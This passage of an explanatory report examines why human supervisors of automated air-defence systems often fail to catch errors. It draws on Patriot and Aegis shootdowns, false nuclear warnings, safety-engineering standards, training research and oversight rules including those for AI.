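Checking 15 tracks at 10 seconds each would have taken two and a half minutes, longer than the time available for a veto when a missile is three minutes away. Echo's commanders could reject the tracks together because they already had a reason to distrust the whole picture. A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready might have started firing. Using automatic mode for mass attacks therefore still depends on a human judging that a mass attack is really happening. Commanders can sometimes make that judgement before the first missile arrives, using intelligence and sensors elsewhere,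 when they have far more time than an operator at a console.

### False nuclear warnings

During the Cold War, people on both sides rejected false warnings of nuclear attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) examined the American cases. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

| Warning | What people saw | Cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
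| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Test data in the live warning system | Satellites and radars reported no attack |
| American command posts, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of incoming missiles | A faulty computer chip | Sensors reported no attack, and displays at different posts disagreed |
| Soviet warning centre, 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | The attack was implausibly small, and ground radars did not confirm it |

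The 1980 fault was almost trivial. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines. These looked like real attack warnings, except that they gave the number of missiles as zero. A chip in the communications equipment failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the command posts received false warnings of incoming missiles.

American forces prepared for a possible attack while officers investigated. Fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. The officers asked satellite and radar operators what their own equipment showed, and in 1979 they established within about ten minutes that there was no attack.

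The Soviet case depended more on one person. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. He told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had decided within about five minutes to report a false alarm, although he was far from certain. He expected a real American attack to involve many more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because they could not detect missiles below the horizon.

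Petrov did not control any weapons, so the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems. The mission had a motive to make the Soviet arrangements sound safe, but if its claim is true, Petrov's report was one input to a longer decision, and a wrong report would have faced further checks.

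These people had more time than Echo's crew. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, though one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Only part of that time is available for thinking, but several minutes were enough to call a radar station or notice that an attack made no sense.

They also had better evidence, because satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways. Warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while radars detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false satellite warning without affecting a radar, and a bad chip in NORAD's communications equipment cannot make a radar hundreds of miles away detect a missile. Two Patriot radars of the same type, close enough to interfere with each other, are a much weaker check.

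Waiting a few minutes was also a real option, because nuclear retaliation could not have protected cities from missiles already on their way. Some leaders feared losing their land-based missiles if they waited, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. Bomber crews could prepare to take off and then shut down their engines. The Patriot tactical director thought he was giving a similarly reversible order when he told the launchers to come to ready.

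The nuclear record also includes the total number of decisions, which accident investigations usually lack. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that, over 18 months, officers had convened 147 times to judge whether a warning might be a real attack. The officers never mistook a false warning for an attack. If those occasions were comparable and independent, zero errors in 147 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%, which would be dangerously high for a decision about nuclear war. Many of the warnings were probably easy to dismiss, so the error rate for convincing ones could be higher.

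The record also does not show that the officers would have recognised a real attack, since none came. Someone who rejected every warning without examining it would have been right every time too. A Patriot crew that rejected every warning in 2003 would not have killed the three airmen, but it would have let nine ballistic missiles through.

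## How safety engineers count a human supervisor as protection

The officers who judged nuclear warnings left a record of 147 decisions. The designer of a new system has no such record, but must still estimate how much protection a human supervisor will give. Safety engineers usually start with this formula:

expected accidents = encounters × P(automation error) × P(person fails to stop it, given that error)

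An encounter is an occasion, such as a friendly aircraft flying past a battery, when the automation could make a dangerous mistake. If the automation makes an error in one encounter in 1,000 and the supervisor misses one error in ten, harm follows in one encounter in 10,000. The table applies these invented rates to the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 war.

| | Errors the supervisor misses | Harm per 10,000 encounters | Harm in 41,000 encounters | Protection |
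|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | All | 10 | 41 | None |
| The supervisor sees good data | 1 in 10 | 1 | 4 | 10-fold |
| The fault also corrupts what the supervisor sees | 8 in 10 | 8 | 33 | 1.25-fold |

The last row shows a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both safeguards. A supervisor looking at corrupted data gives almost no protection, however careful they are. The Tornado's silent transponder and the Gettysburg's broken IFF equipment had similar effects.

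Shared faults can account for most of the risk even when they are fairly rare. If one error in five corrupts the display, the supervisor misses 24% of all errors, and two-thirds of the missed errors are ones that corrupted the display. Training the supervisor to catch every error that leaves the display intact would reduce the share missed only to 16%.

### Encounters that are hard for everyone

The machine and the person can also fail together when the display is sound, because some encounters are difficult for both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model of this kind to AI systems that write and check software. Eckhardt and Lee had devised it for programs written by separate teams. In the terms used here:

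P(harm) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the automation makes most of its errors in the encounters where the supervisor is also most likely to miss them. Here is an invented example with the same averages as before:

| Encounters | Share of the total | Automation errors | Errors the supervisor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
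| Hard | 10% | 91 in 10,000 | 55% |
| Average | | 10 in 10,000 | 10% |

Multiplying the two averages gives one harmful outcome in 10,000 encounters. Calculating the rate separately for each kind of encounter and combining the results gives five in 10,000, because 91% of the automation's errors occur in hard encounters.

Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from an independent source. A ratio of one means the checker and the machine fail independently. The ratio in this example is five, so an army that tested its crews by hiding wrong labels at random would measure a miss rate of 10%, but in service the crews would miss about half of the software's real mistakes.

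Experimental evidence supports this model. Ghanem cites a study by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Analysts of human error use a rougher method, which goes back to Guttmann and Swain's handbook. They judge how strongly one person's failure affects the next person's and choose one of five levels of dependence. The Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, lists formulas for these levels. Under them, a second checker who would fail 10% of the time alone fails about 15% of the time at low dependence, 23% at moderate, 55% at high and always at complete dependence. In this case, the analyst's choice of level can change the estimated failure rate tenfold.

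### The credit for operators in chemical plants

Chemical plants have long relied on operators to respond to alarms. An international standard for their safety systems, IEC 61511, describes a method called layer of protection analysis, in which engineers multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2003), gives the example of a reactor that could overheat, burst a column and start a fire:

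| Event or safeguard | Figure |
|---|---|
| The cooling water fails | Once in 10 years |
| Something ignites the vapour despite controls on electrical equipment | 1 in 10 |
| The control system fails to shut off the steam | 1 in 10 |
| The operator fails to respond to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Someone is in the area despite restricted access | 1 in 10 |
| The relief valve fails | 1 in 100 |
| **All of these together** | **Once in 10 million years** |

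The engineers in the example therefore credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk. They allow this because someone is always in the control room and the alarm uses a different controller from the one that regulates the reactor's temperature. In that edition, a safeguard had to reduce risk at least 100-fold to qualify as an "independent protection layer", so the operator did not qualify as one despite receiving credit.

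Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails one time in ten. It accepts that one in 100 may be possible where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. But ordinary equipment may itself fail too often to allow one in 100. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives two examples, in which the hardware alone failed in 4.5% and 2.4% of cases. At 4.5%, the operator could fail in only about 6% of the remaining cases before the combined failure rate exceeded one in ten.

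The IEC's annex also gives a failure rate of 50% to 100% for people under stress. That category fits a missile crew better than the one-in-ten category does. If the range were right, a supervisor under stress would prevent at most half of the automation's errors. However, the annex presents no data to support the range, and the West Point cadets accepted only about 8% of wrong advice while working quickly, though nobody was in danger.

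#### Testing the credit against the accidents

In a related method, the IEC lets engineers assume that an operator can avert an accident after a safety system has failed, but only under strict conditions. Something must alert the operator to the failure. The operator must have a separate means of shutting the plant down or getting everyone to safety. The operator must also have more than an hour to act, or a period that is definitely long enough. The table compares four shootdowns with the conditions on warning and time, and also shows whether the crew had independent evidence.

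| Shootdown | Did anything alert the crew to the fault? | Did the crew have independent evidence? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No | No | About a minute |
| F/A-18 near Karbala, 2003 | No | Another battery's radar, which may have had the same fault | Seconds |
| Flight 752, 2020 | No | No, because the call to headquarters failed | 10 seconds, according to an Iranian general |
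| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not the people on watch | Some, elsewhere in the strike group | Enough, according to investigators |

None of these crews met the conditions, so an engineer applying the process-industry rules would have had little basis for crediting them with the usual tenfold reduction in risk. Accidents are a biased sample, but an engineer could have checked most of these conditions before anyone fired.

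A safeguard must also be independent of the failure it protects against. The Process Improvement Institute (2026) analyses a plant where an operator might fail to switch storage tanks before one runs low. The ordinary level gauge and its alarm get no credit, because they are part of the cause. A separate level sensor with its own alarm may count, since the operator would have more than an hour to switch tanks. By the same reasoning, the Tornado crew's IFF query deserves no credit, because the missing reply had already helped to produce the hostile label.

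Another part of the standard (IEC, 2003) explains why engineers cannot simply multiply the risk reductions of similar safeguards. If two identical shutdown systems each reduce risk about 3,300-fold, using both reduces it less than ten-million-fold, because they may have the same design mistake or suffer from the same bad maintenance. The IEC suggests making the second system simpler and building it from different parts. It considers shared sensors very likely to make both systems fail together.

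This advice is harder to apply to people. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, points out that the same operator may both run the process and respond when it goes wrong. It calls demonstrating an operator's independence "problematic" and recommends the method only for fairly simple systems.

These figures come from the first edition of IEC 61511, which the IEC replaced in 2016. The collection that the IEC (2026) published in February still consisted mainly of the 2016 texts. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, engineers may now claim two layers of protection within a plant's control system, but only one if that system also caused the problem. The IEC is revising the parent standard, IEC 61508, to clarify how its scope covers AI and human factors. Voting on one part of the revision was due to close on 13 November 2026.

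### Software that only informs an operator

The U.S. military uses another approach for software. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard from 2012, warns that engineers cannot estimate a program's chance of failure from past data as they would for hardware. It therefore bases the amount of checking on how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. For faults that could kill someone, the requirements are:

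| Software control category | What the software does | What engineers must analyse, besides safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene, or shows information that an operator must act on immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
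| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not have to act to prevent an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and provides no safety information | Nothing |

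*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that this scale exists because software with more control needs more work to make sure it is reliable. If engineers skip the required checks, the programme's manager must either pay for them or formally accept the risk.

Patriot's software in semi-automatic mode fits category 2 better than category 3. An operator must complete the command to fire, as in category 3, but that category also requires redundant, independent safeguards. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a single track, an unanswered query and no direct link to headquarters. Where faults could be deadly, category 2 software needs as much checking as category 1 software. On this reading, requiring a person to approve each shot would not have justified any reduction in checking. The danger is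 that an engineer will count the operator as an independent safeguard without examining what the operator can see.

More checking of the code would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the mistake was in the classification criteria. Engineers must analyse requirements even in category 4, so they could have found that mistake in any category from 1 to 4 if they had asked how the software would classify a returning jet. The clock error at Dhahran came from the way the computer stored a number, and an analysis of design or code is much more likely to catch that kind of mistake.

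The Department of Defense ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with removing the hazard first and training, procedures and warning signs last. For hazards that could kill, it advises against relying on that last group alone. Responding to a bad display by telling operators to be more sceptical falls in that group.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is the current version of the standard. Hales (2023) writes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that its main purpose is to add protection for civilians, and lists no change to the software categories. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They expected a new revision if their superiors approved one.

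### Why testing cannot confirm very low error rates

The military standard generally calls an accident "improbable" when its chance is below one in a million. Suppose engineers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

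The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Running three million trials at one a minute, day and night, would take nearly six years. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. A software update may make the old trials irrelevant, and no number of easy trials can show how the system handles a damaged jet descending towards a radar.

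For the same reason, long experience can be weaker evidence than it seems. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes that nuclear command systems had a few false alarms in 50 years but no resulting loss, mostly because their designers were very conservative. She may be right about the cause, but if each year counts as one independent trial, 50 years without a loss is still consistent with a risk of up to 6% a year.

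Testing the automation and the supervisor separately takes fewer trials than testing them together, but only if the testers plant errors for the supervisor to catch. To support a combined failure rate of roughly one in 10,000, engineers might run 3,000 trials of the automation without an error, then show the supervisor 30 errors and see whether the person catches them all. That is 3,030 trials instead of 30,000. Without planted errors, software that makes one error in 1,000 would need about 30,000 encounters to produce those 30 errors. If the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones, the test can badly overestimate how many real errors the supervisor would catch.

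### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson also objects to the idea that accidents begin when something fails. She argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that traditional accident models suit physical devices in fairly simple systems, but are less useful for software, human decisions and organisational culture. Parts that all work as intended can still combine dangerously. Leveson (2004) adds in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that methods built around failures leave out much of what causes accidents in complex systems.

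The loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala supports this argument. After the false track appeared, the launchers and the fire-control computer worked as designed. They responded to a valid order, but the tactical director seems not to have expected its effect.

Leveson's method, STPA, describes a system as a set of control loops. Commanders control operators through rules and training, operators control software through commands, and software controls launchers. Each controller needs feedback about what it controls. The analyst first lists the hazards and the limits that should prevent them, then draws the loops, and then considers how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the action "authorise launch":

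| How the action can be unsafe | In a missile battery |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The operator does not authorise a shot at a real missile |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The operator authorises a shot at a friendly jet |
| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator authorises a shot before anyone has checked the flight data |
| Someone stops it too soon | This does not apply if the authorisation is a single command |

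The analyst then looks for causes throughout the loop. An operator might authorise a shot at a friendly jet because the display labels the jet without showing why, because silence from the jet looks the same as silence from a missile, or because the radio link to headquarters is down. The operator might also misunderstand what the command does in the current mode. Of these causes, only the lost radio link requires a part to break. For each cause, the analyst checks whether the design already prevents it, and recommends a change if it doesn't.

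#### STPA and American missile defence

*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the U.S. Missile Defense Agency used this method on the Ballistic Missile Defense System. The system combines radars, Aegis ships and ground-based interceptors that separate programmes had developed. Each programme had its own safety work, but connecting the components created new risks.

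Their published example is a fictional interceptor system in which a "fire enable" command lets a launch station accept launch orders. They found two ways the station could receive that command by mistake.

In the first, the software sends "fire enable" when an operator declares "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators can choose when old tracks stop being active, such as after a confirmed interception. If an operator turns all these options off, old tracks stay active indefinitely. An accidental "weapons free" would then enable firing immediately, even with no threat in the sky.

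The second arises when engineers test the system with a simulated interceptor. If the launch station switches from the simulator to real interceptors, it takes a moment to report the change, and in that moment a command meant for the test could reach the live launch station.

Every component works as intended in both cases. The first closely resembles the loss of the F/A-18, where a false track was already in the system when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. Analysts who went through every Patriot command in this way would have had a good chance of finding that danger, although it is easier to see after the accident.

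The public account of the real system is much less detailed. Pereira and colleagues write that the assessment identified risks from connecting the different programmes, gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and helped them plan improvements. They do not list the faults they found or compare STPA with another method. Pereira was the system's safety officer and the other two worked for a safety engineering company, so this favourable account comes from people who did the work.

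#### What STPA leaves out

An engineer who has to approve a design can reply that STPA does not provide the number needed to decide. It can show that a supervisor and the software depend on the same sensor, but not whether the protection has fallen to fivefold or to 1.25-fold. It also cannot show whether a delay that prevents some wrong shots would let more real missiles through. The fictional system's specification required inadvertent launches to be "improbable", and a list of possible causes cannot establish that they are. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the risk from a premature "fire enable" depends partly on its likelihood, which they do not estimate.

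They say that an STPA analysis is complete once the analysts have considered every control action, and they count this as an advantage over methods with no clear end. But it is complete only for the system the analysts drew, so if they leave out a headquarters or a maintenance crew, they may miss dangers that come from it.

The analysis also depends on which hazards it covers. In the fictional example, a missing "fire enable" command is not a hazard, because the only hazard under study is an unintended launch. For people under attack, a failure to launch can be deadlier than an unintended launch, so an analysis of missile defence needs to cover both.

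These criticisms show that STPA has limits, but they don't justify a calculation that assumes independence without evidence. Engineers can use STPA to find which errors would also mislead the supervisor, then measure how often supervisors miss those errors. If they skip the first step, they may get a precise miss rate for the wrong kind of error.

### Safety cases for human oversight of AI

People who want to use AI in dangerous work increasingly face the same problem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Human oversight may be part of that argument. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

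In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight as a layer of safety and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a supervisor counts as protection only if they can recognise a problem and have enough control to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

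Safety engineers also distinguish overseers who take over when the AI fails from those who must detect its errors. A safety case needs different evidence for each, because a person who can run the system by hand may still miss a wrong answer while the AI appears to be working.

Ghanem questions whether the independent check has to be a person. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in software. Different AI models, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can all catch some errors the original model missed. Ghanem would keep people to decide what the system should do, take responsibility for it and stop it as a last resort.

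But a second AI model may share much of its training data with the first, even if another company built it. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem also hypothesizes that models that build, defend and test the same software fail together, but this has not been established. People's judgments can also lose their independence, for instance if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own.

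A safety case that credits a human supervisor therefore needs to measure how often the supervisor misses the AI's errors under working conditions. It should also count the correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. In the example at the start of this section, a supervisor with good data prevents nine harmful outcomes in 10,000 encounters, while one with corrupted data prevents two. If the second supervisor also caused harm by overriding the machine in three encounters in 10,000, the system would be safer without that supervisor.

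## Changes to design, training and rules meant to make supervision work

An operator who sees the same corrupted data as the software adds almost no protection, so improving supervision often starts with the display. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) lists what airline pilots should be able to see about their automation, including its current state, its limits, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. The Gettysburg's watch team lacked such information about their IFF system, and the tactical director near Karbala lacked information about what readying the launchers would do.

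Mumaw argues from aviation examples. Experimenters have tested several of the same ideas, though seldom with weapons crews.

### Warning the crew about a bad sensor

A ship could test its IFF equipment by regularly querying a friendly aircraft at a known position, such as its own helicopter. If no reply appeared, the display could mark IFF as unreliable, and the crew would know not to treat a missing reply from another aircraft as a sign that it is hostile.

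The earlier Gettysburg illustration, in which one unknown contact in ten was a missile, compared working IFF equipment with broken equipment. This table adds the cases in between:

| Chance that the ship's IFF has failed | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 1 in 20 | 65% |
| 1 in 5 | 35% |
| Certain | 10% |

Even a small chance of a fault makes an unanswered query much weaker evidence. No crew will calculate this during an attack, so the display has to make the uncertainty obvious.

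In a related 2009 study, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands gave 24 participants a simulated combat identification aid that, like IFF, could recognise only friends with working transponders and marked everyone else "unknown". The half who learned how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as its reliability changed. However, they received only a general figure, and no participant had to deal with equipment that broke during a battle.

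An automatic check can miss an intermittent fault like the one on the Gettysburg. Crews would also learn to ignore the warnings if minor faults often triggered them. Even a correct warning doesn't identify the contact, so the crew still needs other evidence and time to use it.

### Confidence levels and graded alarms

Showing the software's confidence could help an operator decide which labels to doubt, since a bare "hostile" label looks the same whether a track barely met the criteria or matched them perfectly. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a confidence display in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that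 was not working.

Alarm designers can do something similar by replacing a single alarm with grades such as "possible" and "probable". In the earlier base-rate example, nine alarms were real and 41 were false, so 18% were real. If the software marked eight of the real alarms and four of the false ones as "probable", two-thirds of the "probable" alarms would be real, compared with one in 38 of the "possible" ones. The crew would then know which alarms deserved more of its time. If the grades were unrelated to whether a missile was real, about 18% of the alarms in each group would be real, and the grades wouldn't help the crew.

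Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found in 2014 that people with a graded alarm did better than people with an ordinary one at responding to alarms and at a second task. They did best when they could also check the raw data. But Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did no better with a three-level collision alert than with a two-level one. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers also seem to have ignored their aid's figures for the strength of its evidence.

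Confidence scores would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a score based on the software's broad criteria might have been high. Engineers would also need many examples to make the scores accurate, and few are available from real missile attacks.

### Raw data and independent evidence

Another way to help operators catch bad advice is to show them the data behind it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) reports experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to steer aircraft out of each other's way. After working perfectly for several blocks of trials, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one of the aircraft in conflict with a third.

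Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, which made their altitudes easy to compare. People without it resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed, but the drop was much smaller among people who had it. Those with the display also did slightly better when the aid was right, and they knew more about the state of the airspace when questioned.

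This result is more encouraging than the earlier experiments with web agents and used-car prices, in which seeing more of an AI's reasoning did little to help people reject its mistakes. One likely reason is that the side view showed controllers the third aircraft, so they could check the recommendation directly without having to judge whether the aid's reasoning sounded sensible.

But the side view was always correct. Wickens notes that the experiment did not test a failure of the automation that supports people's awareness. The experiment therefore cannot show what would have helped the operator who shot down Flight 752. If Iran's account is accurate, his raw bearings were wrong, and he needed a source independent of his radar, such as a list of departures from Tehran's airport.

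Checking a second source takes time, and the link to it can fail, as it did that morning. Connecting units can also spread mistakes between them, as may have happened near Karbala. Sharing the measurements behind a label, along with the type of sensor that made them, would be safer than sharing the label alone.

### A system that waits for consent

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls keeping Patriot's launchers on standby a poor solution and describes its replacement, a feature called Weapon Safe. An operator must now explicitly consent to an engagement while Weapon Safe is on. This should prevent a repeat of the accident near Karbala.

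Weapon Safe thus makes holding fire the default. Unlike shutting down a chemical plant, holding fire is not always the safe choice, so Weapon Safe suits times when friendly aircraft are in greater danger than the people the battery protects.

The article gives no figures for how many wrong shots the feature has prevented or how many correct ones it has delayed. It does report that changes to the controls altered how crews used Patriot, so the crews needed more training as well, which mildly surprised Hawley's team.

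### Practice with automation that fails

Experiencing a machine's mistakes seems to affect people more than being told about them, though telling them is easier. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey showed this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some only heard that the aid could be wrong, while others also received wrong diagnoses during training.

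The experimenters then recorded how much of the relevant data each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures checked more, but still not everything they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Because the experiment had so few participants, it is better evidence that failure training increases checking than that it prevents accidents.

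Practice can also help with rare events. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people often miss rare items in cluttered pictures, and in 2007 they found a partial remedy. They gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. When targets became rare again, people continued to report them more readily. The practice had made them more willing to say "yes" but no better at seeing targets, so it also increases false alarms.

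Airport security staff practise spotting weapons while they work, because software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. Using this method on a live missile watch would be dangerous, because a crew that knew some tracks were planted might dismiss a real missile as a test. Crews would have to practise in simulators or off duty.

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wrote that training should teach operators how reliable the automation is, why it fails and which situations make failure likely, so that they know when to trust it and when to doubt it. This requires developers to push the system until it fails and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could make the right decisions.

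They also warn, following the engineer Jens Rasmussen, that a known fault soon becomes routine once crews train for it. A crew may learn to recognise a landing jet mislabelled as a missile and still be unable to handle a fault that looks different.

### Time to become an expert

Hawley and colleagues compared how long people trained before qualifying for Patriot and for a similar civilian job. The training times include experience in the unit or control centre.

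| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| U.S. air traffic controller for high-altitude routes | 28 to 40 months |

American enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. Israeli trainees studied only the air battle, and an operator who later failed one of the regular practical exams automatically lost permission to serve on alert. The table shows that other organisations thought similar work took more than three times as long to learn. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either comparison gives the right length of training, and they do not compare error rates.

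The laboratory later worked with the army's air defence school on a trial in which expert instructors gave soldiers from an operational Patriot unit more demanding training. The Armed Forces Journal article describes the results as positive, without giving figures. Units could then buy extra training equipment, but the army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, concluded from another Patriot test that the system needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

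Hawley's team thought operators needed several years of full-time work to become competent, but the army moved its soldiers between jobs too often for many of them to get that much experience.

### What changed in the army

In 2017 Hawley named three requirements for using unreliable automation prudently. First, users must accept that the system is fallible and build trust through experience, situation by situation. Second, crews need a high level of expertise, which comes from practising difficult cases. Third, developers need to test a design with its operators while they can still change it. Hawley calls the usual military process an "irreversible waterfall" because most serious testing happens when development is nearly over.

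The army has come closest to meeting the first. Hawley thinks its most important change after 2003 was to accept that Patriot is not always right. The army added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to query the system about its labels. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and operators still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Hawley also saw the waterfall problem continue in Patriot and in the programmes meant to succeed it.

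Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring when the army tested new Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not trained for, which is consistent with Rasmussen's warning. Hawley gives no error rate, and testers deliberately create difficult situations, so the changes may have helped even though they did not remove the problem.

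### Patriot and Aegis crews

Organisations can use similar automation in very different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets and fire without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and taught them that the equipment could fail.

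Kahn and colleagues conclude that the army's organisation favoured the machine's decisions and the navy's favoured human ones. The equipment may explain part of the difference. Aegis crews can choose separately whether to automate IFF queries, assign identities automatically and remove false tracks automatically, while Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing.

The navy also set its scepticism aside when time was short. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would fire despite knowing that silence was weak evidence. The Gettysburg's crew made much the same inference 33 years later, though no public account links their decision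 to the manual.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that favouring human judgement does not prevent disasters. Their report came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, so it does not cover that incident. Comparing the two services' accidents cannot establish which approach is safer, because nobody has published how many dangerous encounters each service's crews handled correctly.

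### What changed in the navy

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the navy combined its $55 million of Aegis repairs with new training. TWZ reports that the navy began 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships.

The repairs should help every crew, including those that would never have noticed the fault. Training seems more likely to correct the failure to speak up and the false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. Public accounts of the changes give no data on whether crews now make fewer mistakes. The navy could collect some by disabling IFF during exercises without telling the crews and recording how long each watch team takes to notice.

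### What American and European rules require

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy does not require a human in the loop and never uses that phrase. Instead, it requires a demanding review by senior officials of proposals for autonomous weapons, unless an exemption applies.

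The department issued a new version in January 2023, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls the first major update since 2012. The new version requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and feedback on the system's status. It also exempts from the senior review many supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the weapons in these accidents, are systems of this kind, so they would often be exempt from the review but would still have to meet the design and testing requirements.

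A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it, so the requirements may have changed since 2023.

A week after the memorandum, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He asked what would protect people if a new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgement. His office lists six questions, including how the directive would prevent friendly fire.

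Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These rules matter for supervisors in hospitals, employment and other civilian fields, but the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

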